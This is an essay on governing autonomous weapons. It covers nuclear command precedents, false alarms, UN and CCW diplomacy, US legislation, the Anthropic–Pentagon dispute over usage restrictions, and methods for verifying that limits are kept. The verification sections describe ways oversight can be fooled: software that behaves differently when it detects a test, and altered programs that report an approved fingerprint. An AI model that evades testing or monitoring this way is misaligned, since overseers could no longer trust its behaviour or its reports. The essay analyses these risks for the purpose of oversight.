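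Engineers can copy the way nuclear locks separate having a weapon from having permission to use it. An autonomous munition could require a coded message before it moves from searching to attacking, and the code could expire after an hour. The conditions that make nuclear locks tolerable would be much harder to copy. A president may never send the code, so a few extra minutes of procedure do little harm in ordinary times. An army that launches a thousand drones a day would need a thousand codes to arrive on time over links that the enemy is jamming. It would be tempted to unlock everything before take-off, as Blair said the Air Force had done.

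### Predelegation and Perimeter

Even with locks on nuclear weapons, a government has to decide who can order their use if the person with the codes is dead. President Eisenhower approved predelegation in 1957, and by the end of 1959 senior commanders had written instructions allowing them to use nuclear weapons against an attack if there was no time, or no way, to get a decision from the president. Eisenhower worried that officers might misjudge a crisis, but also that a surprise attack on Washington would paralyse the rest of the force. His successors secretly kept versions of the arrangement for years.

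The US instructions for using nuclear weapons if the president could not give orders were a delegated decision rule that people would carry out, and they could be badly wrong. Notes of a White House meeting in October 1968 record that, if the president had died or could not be found, the plan then in force called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental. President Johnson's advisers had the plan changed so that a response could be limited and could be directed at only one of the two countries. The flaw had gone uncorrected in a document that very few people could read, which is a reason to let more lawyers and engineers see a delegated rule before a crisis.

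Giving the instructions to a person provided some protection against a flaw like that. A general with predelegated authority could decide that the instructions did not fit the situation and hold fire, whereas software would have carried them out.

The Soviet Union built Perimeter for the same problem, and it entered service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on command systems, described it to the journalist David Hoffman for *The Dead Hand* (2009). In his account, it worked in several steps:

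1. In a crisis, the leadership switched the system on.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as light, radiation and seismic shocks.
3. The system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff.
4. If explosions had occurred and the headquarters did not answer, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. If the crew decided to act, they launched command rockets, which flew over the country and sent launch orders to the surviving missiles.

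On this account, Perimeter was semi-automatic. Software controlled when the crew received authority, and the crew decided whether to use it. Other Soviet officers and designers gave American interviewers conflicting versions in the 1990s. Some described a design that would launch without a crew, but they disagreed about whether the military had rejected or adopted it. Yarynich's account is detailed and he knew the system well, but no outsider has inspected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimeter still existed, but that does not establish how it works now.

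Even in the version with a crew, the people in the bunker would have been under great pressure, with no superior to ask and the machine's lights indicating that their country was under nuclear attack. Yarynich thought the system made war less likely, because leaders who trusted it to retaliate had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. That is the best argument for delegating such a decision, but it depends on the enemy knowing about the system, and the Soviet Union kept it secret.

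### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air-defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because somebody had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Within minutes, officers checked the warning satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Several command centres had shown the same false attack at once, but their agreement did not confirm it because they were all receiving data from one source.

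On 3 June 1980, displays showed changing numbers of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. A faulty computer chip, worth less than a dollar, had been inserting random digits into messages. The false alarm happened again three days later. Officers dismissed the warnings partly because the numbers made no sense as an attack and differed between command posts.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had minutes to assess the warning and reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed any. The satellites had probably registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so it is not certain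 that his decision prevented a nuclear war.

A simple calculation shows the value of a separate source. Suppose satellites and radar each produce one ten-minute false alarm every five years. If the errors are independent, the chance that a given false satellite alarm overlaps with a false radar alarm is about one in 130,000. If a single computer feeds both displays, the chance may be close to one. The same reasoning applies directly to autonomous weapons and network defences.

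People caught all three errors because they had several minutes and a reason to doubt. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, but the crew of a ship under attack by cruise missiles may have 30 seconds to respond, and network software acts in milliseconds. Petrov's example therefore supports keeping a person involved in decisions that allow time for a second look, such as a planned strike on a building, but it is little help when there is no such time.

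A fair count would also include the occasions when human judgement made things worse, which people are less likely to remember. For example, Iran Air Flight 655 was shot down because a crew overrode correct data under stress.

### The pledge to keep people in control of nuclear use

Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022, but Russia joined neither statement.

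Congress put a related principle into the annual defence act that Biden signed in December 2024. Section 1638 makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The section also covers the messages units use to check that an order is genuine. But it is only a statement of policy and does not provide for penalties or inspections.

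Both texts are narrow, leaving governments free to use AI in the satellites and displays used to warn a president of an attack, where all three false alarms began. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems, and the United States and Russia voted against it. Nuclear powers have been more willing to promise that a person will decide whether to use nuclear weapons than to discuss AI's role in the information that person receives.

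The pledge was probably easy to make because neither government wanted software to start a nuclear war, and neither had to dismantle anything or admit an inspector. It could still be useful if it makes officials on each side less afraid that the other has built a system that launches nuclear weapons automatically, but it offers limited reassurance in a crisis because nobody can check that either side is keeping it.

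### How the precedents compare

| Rule | Can outsiders inspect it? | Can the owner change it? | Value of what states gave up | Who holds the weapon | Time for a human decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour limit on drifting mines | By recovering a mine | Not once laid | Low | Many navies | None after laying |
| Self-deactivating landmines | By testing recovered mines | Not once laid | Low to moderate | Many armies | None after laying |
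| Ban on blinding lasers | Partly, from the design | With new hardware | Low | Almost nobody | Seconds |
| Ban on anti-personnel mines | Fairly well | With new production | High on a threatened border | Many armies and armed groups | None after laying |
| Human control of nuclear use | Hardly at all | By secret order | Very low | Nine states | Minutes |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | Hardware yes, software poorly | By update | High | A growing number of states and groups | Seconds to hours |
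| Limits on automated cyber response | Hardly at all | By update | High | Anyone with a network | Milliseconds to days |

The bottom two rows combine high value, many holders, and a limit that the owner can change without others seeing. No older rule had to deal with all three together. The rows above them suggest that states keep rules that require them to give up little. A time limit that matches how armies already fight could follow the example of the 30-day mine. A ban on autonomous attacks on people looks more like the Ottawa treaty, and might hold among most states but fail along the most dangerous borders.

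Physical limits transfer best. A small battery or a missing radio transmitter constrains an autonomous weapon as it did a mine, and an inspector can check for either. The nuclear practice of keeping the means of authorizing use away from the weapon's holder also transfers well, at least for weapons that an army rarely uses. Treaty supporters can draw on several of these examples at once, as the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* does. It argues that no single source is a model but that starting from nothing would slow negotiations needlessly.

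The evidence for any general pattern is thin. Crootof's list has twelve conditions. If each is either present or absent, there are 4,096 possible combinations, but there have been at most a few dozen attempts to ban a weapon. The laser ban met nearly all the conditions, so nobody can tell which of them made it last. States also tend to negotiate about weapons they can do without, which makes bans look more effective than they would be if applied to weapons picked at random.

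No state has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake in about 80 years, but that record is too short to show that the risk is low. If the yearly risk had been constant and the years independent, a risk as high as 3.7% a year would still be compatible with the record at the usual 95% confidence level. Drone forces can estimate their failure rate more precisely because they fly more than 80 missions a month and can count how often their limits fail.

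## Who can make the limits binding

A drone force's count of how often its limits fail means little if the government can change those limits whenever they become inconvenient. For example, if only an order limits an army's munitions to one hour of searching, a general can quickly extend that time. A treaty, a statute or a supplier's contract would each make the change harder, but in different ways.

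| Where the one-hour limit is written | Who has to accept it | Who can remove it | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new protocol to the CCW | Every government at the talks, then each state that joins | Any member, for itself, by leaving | A year, or until the end of a war it is fighting |
| An American statute | Both houses of Congress and normally the president | A later Congress | Usually months |
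| A supplier's contract | The supplier and the Pentagon | The two together, or the Pentagon by changing supplier | Hours to months |

### The vote in New York and the mandate in Geneva

In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Anews reports that the ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. A year earlier, the committee had voted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a text that seems to have been milder. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), that text asked the CCW's members to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The full Assembly then adopted it by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

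About 84% of the UN's members supported the 2026 text in committee, but a resolution of this kind does not bind them. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

At the CCW's review conference, held from 16 to 21 November, the seven states that wanted to start treaty negotiations failed to do so. Brazil was one of the seven, and its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

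The conference agreed instead that states would "elaborate" an instrument within two years, building on the elements from September. According to Anews, the expert group will also recommend what legal status the instrument should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's Swiss president said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Under the agreed wording, a government can help elaborate a text while maintaining that it will never accept a treaty. In 2028 the members will again decide by consensus, so a state that refused binding rules this year can refuse them then.

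The United States, Russia and Israel opposed a commitment to binding rules, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Russia also raised procedural objections that forced several formal meetings to be cancelled early in the week, and campaigners blamed it most for the result. All three governments had already voted in 2025 against a separate resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 to 5. That resolution mainly arranged informal exchanges of views in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), so the three governments have also opposed some non-binding discussions.

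Supporters of a treaty disagreed about the November outcome. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and said that states "must find a way to deliver" on the call by the 163. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. But she acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

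The 163 states could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the General Assembly adopted it by a vote a few days later. Russia never signed that treaty, and the United States signed but never ratified it. A treaty on autonomous weapons adopted this way would probably be finished sooner and include more limits than a CCW protocol, but several of the states with the most advanced weapons would not join. It could still affect those states indirectly if their allies joined and refused to host or buy weapons that the treaty forbids.

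Russia's procedural dispute may have done more damage than the change of verb. Disagreements over procedure kept the conference from reviewing how members are carrying out the convention's existing rules, including those on mines. Nakamitsu called this "very unfortunate" in Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Members would depend on the same meetings to check compliance with a new protocol.

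### What Congress has required and what it may add

Congress has made it harder for the Pentagon to waive its directive on autonomous weapons without lawmakers knowing. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, reproduced by AGORA, requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver under the directive or its successor. Each notice must explain the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified, though the secretary can add a classified annex.

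The directive sets no expiry date for a waiver, but the statute at least requires an official to write down an expected one. Congress may not learn of a waiver for a month, however, and troops could use the weapon in that time. The reporting duty also covers only waivers, so if the rewritten directive stopped requiring senior review for some class of weapon, the Pentagon would have no waiver to report. Nor does the duty cover a program that acts against attacking computers, because the directive excludes cyberspace capabilities.

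The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027, finished on 10 June, would go much further by putting the review process itself into statute. As Arms Control Today describes it, the draft would require military AI and autonomous weapons to:

- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or shut them down;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give the people in charge enough data to monitor them;
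- keep records of the data and logic behind the selection of targets;
- comply with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy.

The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which is firmer than the statement of policy Congress passed in 2024.

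The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but would leave the details to the department. The Pentagon could comply with the House version one year and rewrite the directive again the next, whereas under the Senate version it would need a new act of Congress to drop the senior review.

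Neither committee tried to stop the military from using autonomous weapons. The Senate text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and a person on the loop would seem to satisfy its supervision rule. The text also repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though the list above makes the phrase more specific than the directive does.

When Arms Control Today described the Senate rules' path through Congress as uncertain, only committees had approved the House and Senate texts. Congress does not appear to have enacted either version by early December 2026. The two houses have to agree on one text, and the Senate's more specific duties are an obvious candidate to drop in negotiations.

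Even if the limits survive, someone has to carry them out. The Senate committee would make the Pentagon's testing director responsible for checking that autonomous systems work against an adversary who adapts, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Congress can restore the money, but it would have to do so every year, so a future Congress could weaken the testing without repealing any of the statute.

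### Anthropic's two restrictions

A supplier can also set limits by selling software on the condition that the buyer not use it for certain purposes. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, did this with the Pentagon, and the resulting dispute has reached two federal courts. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes documents from both sides.

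American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

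Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He said the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models fail and were not meant to second-guess the department's operational expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In a public statement on 26 February 2026, he accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but argued that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values.

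Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told Anthropic two days earlier that its concerns were understandable, but that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. That afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, which he accused of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

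On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In a four-page memo giving the reasons, his under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, objected that Anthropic's terms would constrain the department "beyond what is in the law" and that the company wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its restrictions. If that account is right, his objection was serious, because a crew with 30 seconds to stop a missile can't telephone a supplier. The judge, Rita Lin, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational restriction other than its usage terms.

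Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government later backed away from this claim, and Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about new contract wording: "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts and two statutes

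The government had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged them separately. In California, Lin granted a preliminary injunction in March (*Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*). On 27 August, she ruled for the company on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair process. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that it did not fit Anthropic. She stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose its suppliers.

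The appeals court in Washington, which had refused in April to suspend the other designation, upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges did not doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought its motive irrelevant. They also said they did not dispute Lin's conclusions under the first statute.

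According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that enforces its restrictions openly and honestly does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers.

After both rulings, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. The appeals court's decision does not bar other federal agencies from using Anthropic's products.

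On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later Morse wrote that a rehearing was likely, because the full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

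If the September ruling stands, suppliers will have a reason to build into weapons only the limits that the Pentagon requests, or to agree on each limit in writing before training a model. Under the majority's reasoning, if an engineer trained a model to refuse to select human targets, the Pentagon could treat that refusal as manipulation if it believed its contract entitled it to a model that could select them.

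### The June memorandum on suppliers

President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security set a general policy on suppliers while the courts were still considering Anthropic's case. It requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

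Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted inconsistently with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers subcontractors. An agency can make exceptions for up to a year, and its head must report each one to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Unlike the notices about weapons waivers, these reports do not have to go to Congress. Nguyen and Horowitz note that observers largely consider the termination clause a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

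The ban on unapproved changes makes sense for safety as well as for military control, because a commander who relies on tested software does not want its maker to replace it suddenly. The clause on preventing use is harder to interpret. Anthropic's restrictions were contractual promises that the company had no technical means of enforcing, so on a narrow reading they did not enable it to prevent any use. On a broad reading, the ability to sue or to end the contract might be enough. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the memorandum as an attempt to compel AI companies to comply with the administration's policies.

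### Whether companies should set limits at all

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. It also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or put conditions on access to important technology creates an operational risk, even if it means no harm.

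There are good reasons not to leave these limits to companies. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. If an army bought targeting software from three companies with three sets of terms, what a brigade could do might depend on which program it had installed. A company can also drop its principles to win a large contract, and the public has no right to object. People who approve of Anthropic's two restrictions might disapprove of a supplier that refused to let its software be used to defend a particular ally.

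In a brief on 20 October, seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, argued that no company can promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a supply-chain designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also feared the government would lose access to advanced models.

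Another reply is that refusing to sell something for a particular purpose is different from commanding an army. The Pentagon could buy elsewhere. An article cited in the California case reports that OpenAI, a rival, announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. This reply is weaker if only one company makes a model good enough for the job, because that company's refusal then works much like a veto.

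Neither reply shows that suppliers are a good source of permanent limits. The argument from democracy is sound, but it supports a statute better than it supports unlimited discretion for the Pentagon, since Congress is elected too. "All lawful uses" is a very weak limit where no law applies, and the executive itself issued the directive that fills some of those gaps. Until Congress acts, a supplier's terms may be one of the few limits that the Pentagon did not write. Those terms are also weak. Lin noted that Anthropic cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its model, so the company might never learn of a breach.

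### Two identical drones

Governments that sign treaties limiting autonomous weapons cannot easily verify compliance by inspecting hardware. Two drones from the same production line may have the same camera, computer and warhead, but one waits for an operator's approval before it dives on a vehicle, while a technician has switched that step off in the other. An inspector who takes both apart will find no physical difference.

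Watching these weapons in combat may not help either. As Anews notes, public information does not always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. In the case of the Kargu-2 in Libya, for example, even a missing data link would not settle whether a person chose the target.

Inspectors could compare software instead. A state would declare a fingerprint of its approved program, a short number that a standard formula computes from the whole program. Changing even one character of the program would change the fingerprint. The state would not have to reveal the program itself, since an enemy who knew how it recognises tanks could build better decoys. The fingerprint has to cover the settings as well, or it would be the same for both drones.

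If inspectors check *n* drones chosen at random from a large fleet, and a share *q* of the fleet runs undeclared software, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If 10% of the fleet is in violation, 22 checks give a 90% chance of finding at least one case. If 1% is in violation, inspectors need about 230 checks for the same chance.

Checking a weapon's software against an approved version doesn't show what the weapon runs at other times, because an army could load the approved version just before an inspection and remove it afterwards. Inspectors also need to read the program that is actually running, and an altered program can report the approved version's fingerprint as its own. A sealed chip that measures the software independently would make cheating harder, but someone would have to trust the chip's maker. Few armies would let a rival's inspectors connect equipment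 to weapons they may soon use.

### Logs, declared tests and inquiries

Logs can cover the time between inspections. For each flight, a useful log would record the software's fingerprint, the commander's limits, what the sensors reported, who approved the strike and how long that person took. Engineers can make each entry include a fingerprint of the one before, so that nobody can later delete or alter an entry without breaking the chain. If an independent office receives the latest fingerprint every day, the army can't rebuild the whole chain without being detected either. A program can still record something false. An exploding munition also destroys its own log, and jamming may prevent it from sending a copy first.

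Declared test procedures let outsiders judge a system's behaviour without seeing its code. A state could publish how it checks that a drone never attacks a new target after losing its link, and invite observers to watch 300 trials. The June memorandum could help, because it required the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard testing methods for military AI by 3 October, including methods for checking that a system conforms to its requirements. However, it requires these methods to be published only "where appropriate".

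Testing can fail as a check because software can detect a test and behave differently during it. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions when it detected laboratory conditions. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. The equivalent for weapons would be to compare test results with logs and wreckage from combat, which is much harder to arrange than a road test.

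An inquiry into a suspicious strike can use all of these records. Suppose a drone kills civilians at a market, and its government claims that an operator chose the target. If the government deposited a digital fingerprint of that day's log before anyone complained, it can later show investigators the log, and they can confirm that nobody has changed it since. Making no deposit or refusing to open the log would not prove the government's guilt, but the government would lose the best way to clear itself.

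The Senate committee's incident repository would also record near misses, such as a drone that locks on to a bus before an operator stops it. Near misses are probably far more common than wrongful strikes and would reveal a faulty limit sooner. But crews have to report them, and if a report ends an officer's career, the repository will stay nearly empty and the weapon will look safe. Aviation authorities have dealt with this by giving limited protection to pilots who report their own mistakes, and an army could do the same.

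### How to tell that a limit is being kept

Suppose the army with the one-hour search limit flies 1,000 missions but produces only 950 logs, none of which shows a search longer than an hour. The 50 flights without logs could include anywhere from zero to 50 violations, because they are not a random sample. A crew that broke the rule has a reason to get rid of the log, and a drone that searched for too long is more likely to have crashed. An auditor should count every missing log as a possible violation until somebody explains it.

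Some of the 950 logs are also more useful than others. If 800 of those drones found a target within 20 minutes, they never came near the limit, so their logs provide little evidence about whether it works. The logs of the 150 that reached one hour and stopped are much better evidence. For a rule about place or target type, an auditor should likewise look for occasions when the limit blocked a strike that the software would otherwise have made. If there are none, either the limit was never needed or it was not working, and the auditor can only find out which by testing it.

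Auditors would then want some evidence that the army does not control, such as a few recovered drones whose memories match the deposited logs, or video from a town that shows when a drone arrived. The approval times should also be plausible for a person, because approvals that all take exactly 0.2 seconds probably come from a script.

A congressional committee or an inspector general with the right clearances could get most of this evidence today, if the Pentagon kept the records. A supplier could get some of it. The version of Claude made for national security work already records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. If the Pentagon agreed, a cleared auditor could examine them and tell Anthropic only whether anyone appeared to have broken its terms.

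A rival government would get almost no information about a weapon's decision rules, and would have little reason to believe what it was given. It would do better to rely on physical limits, such as a battery too small to power a nine-hour search.
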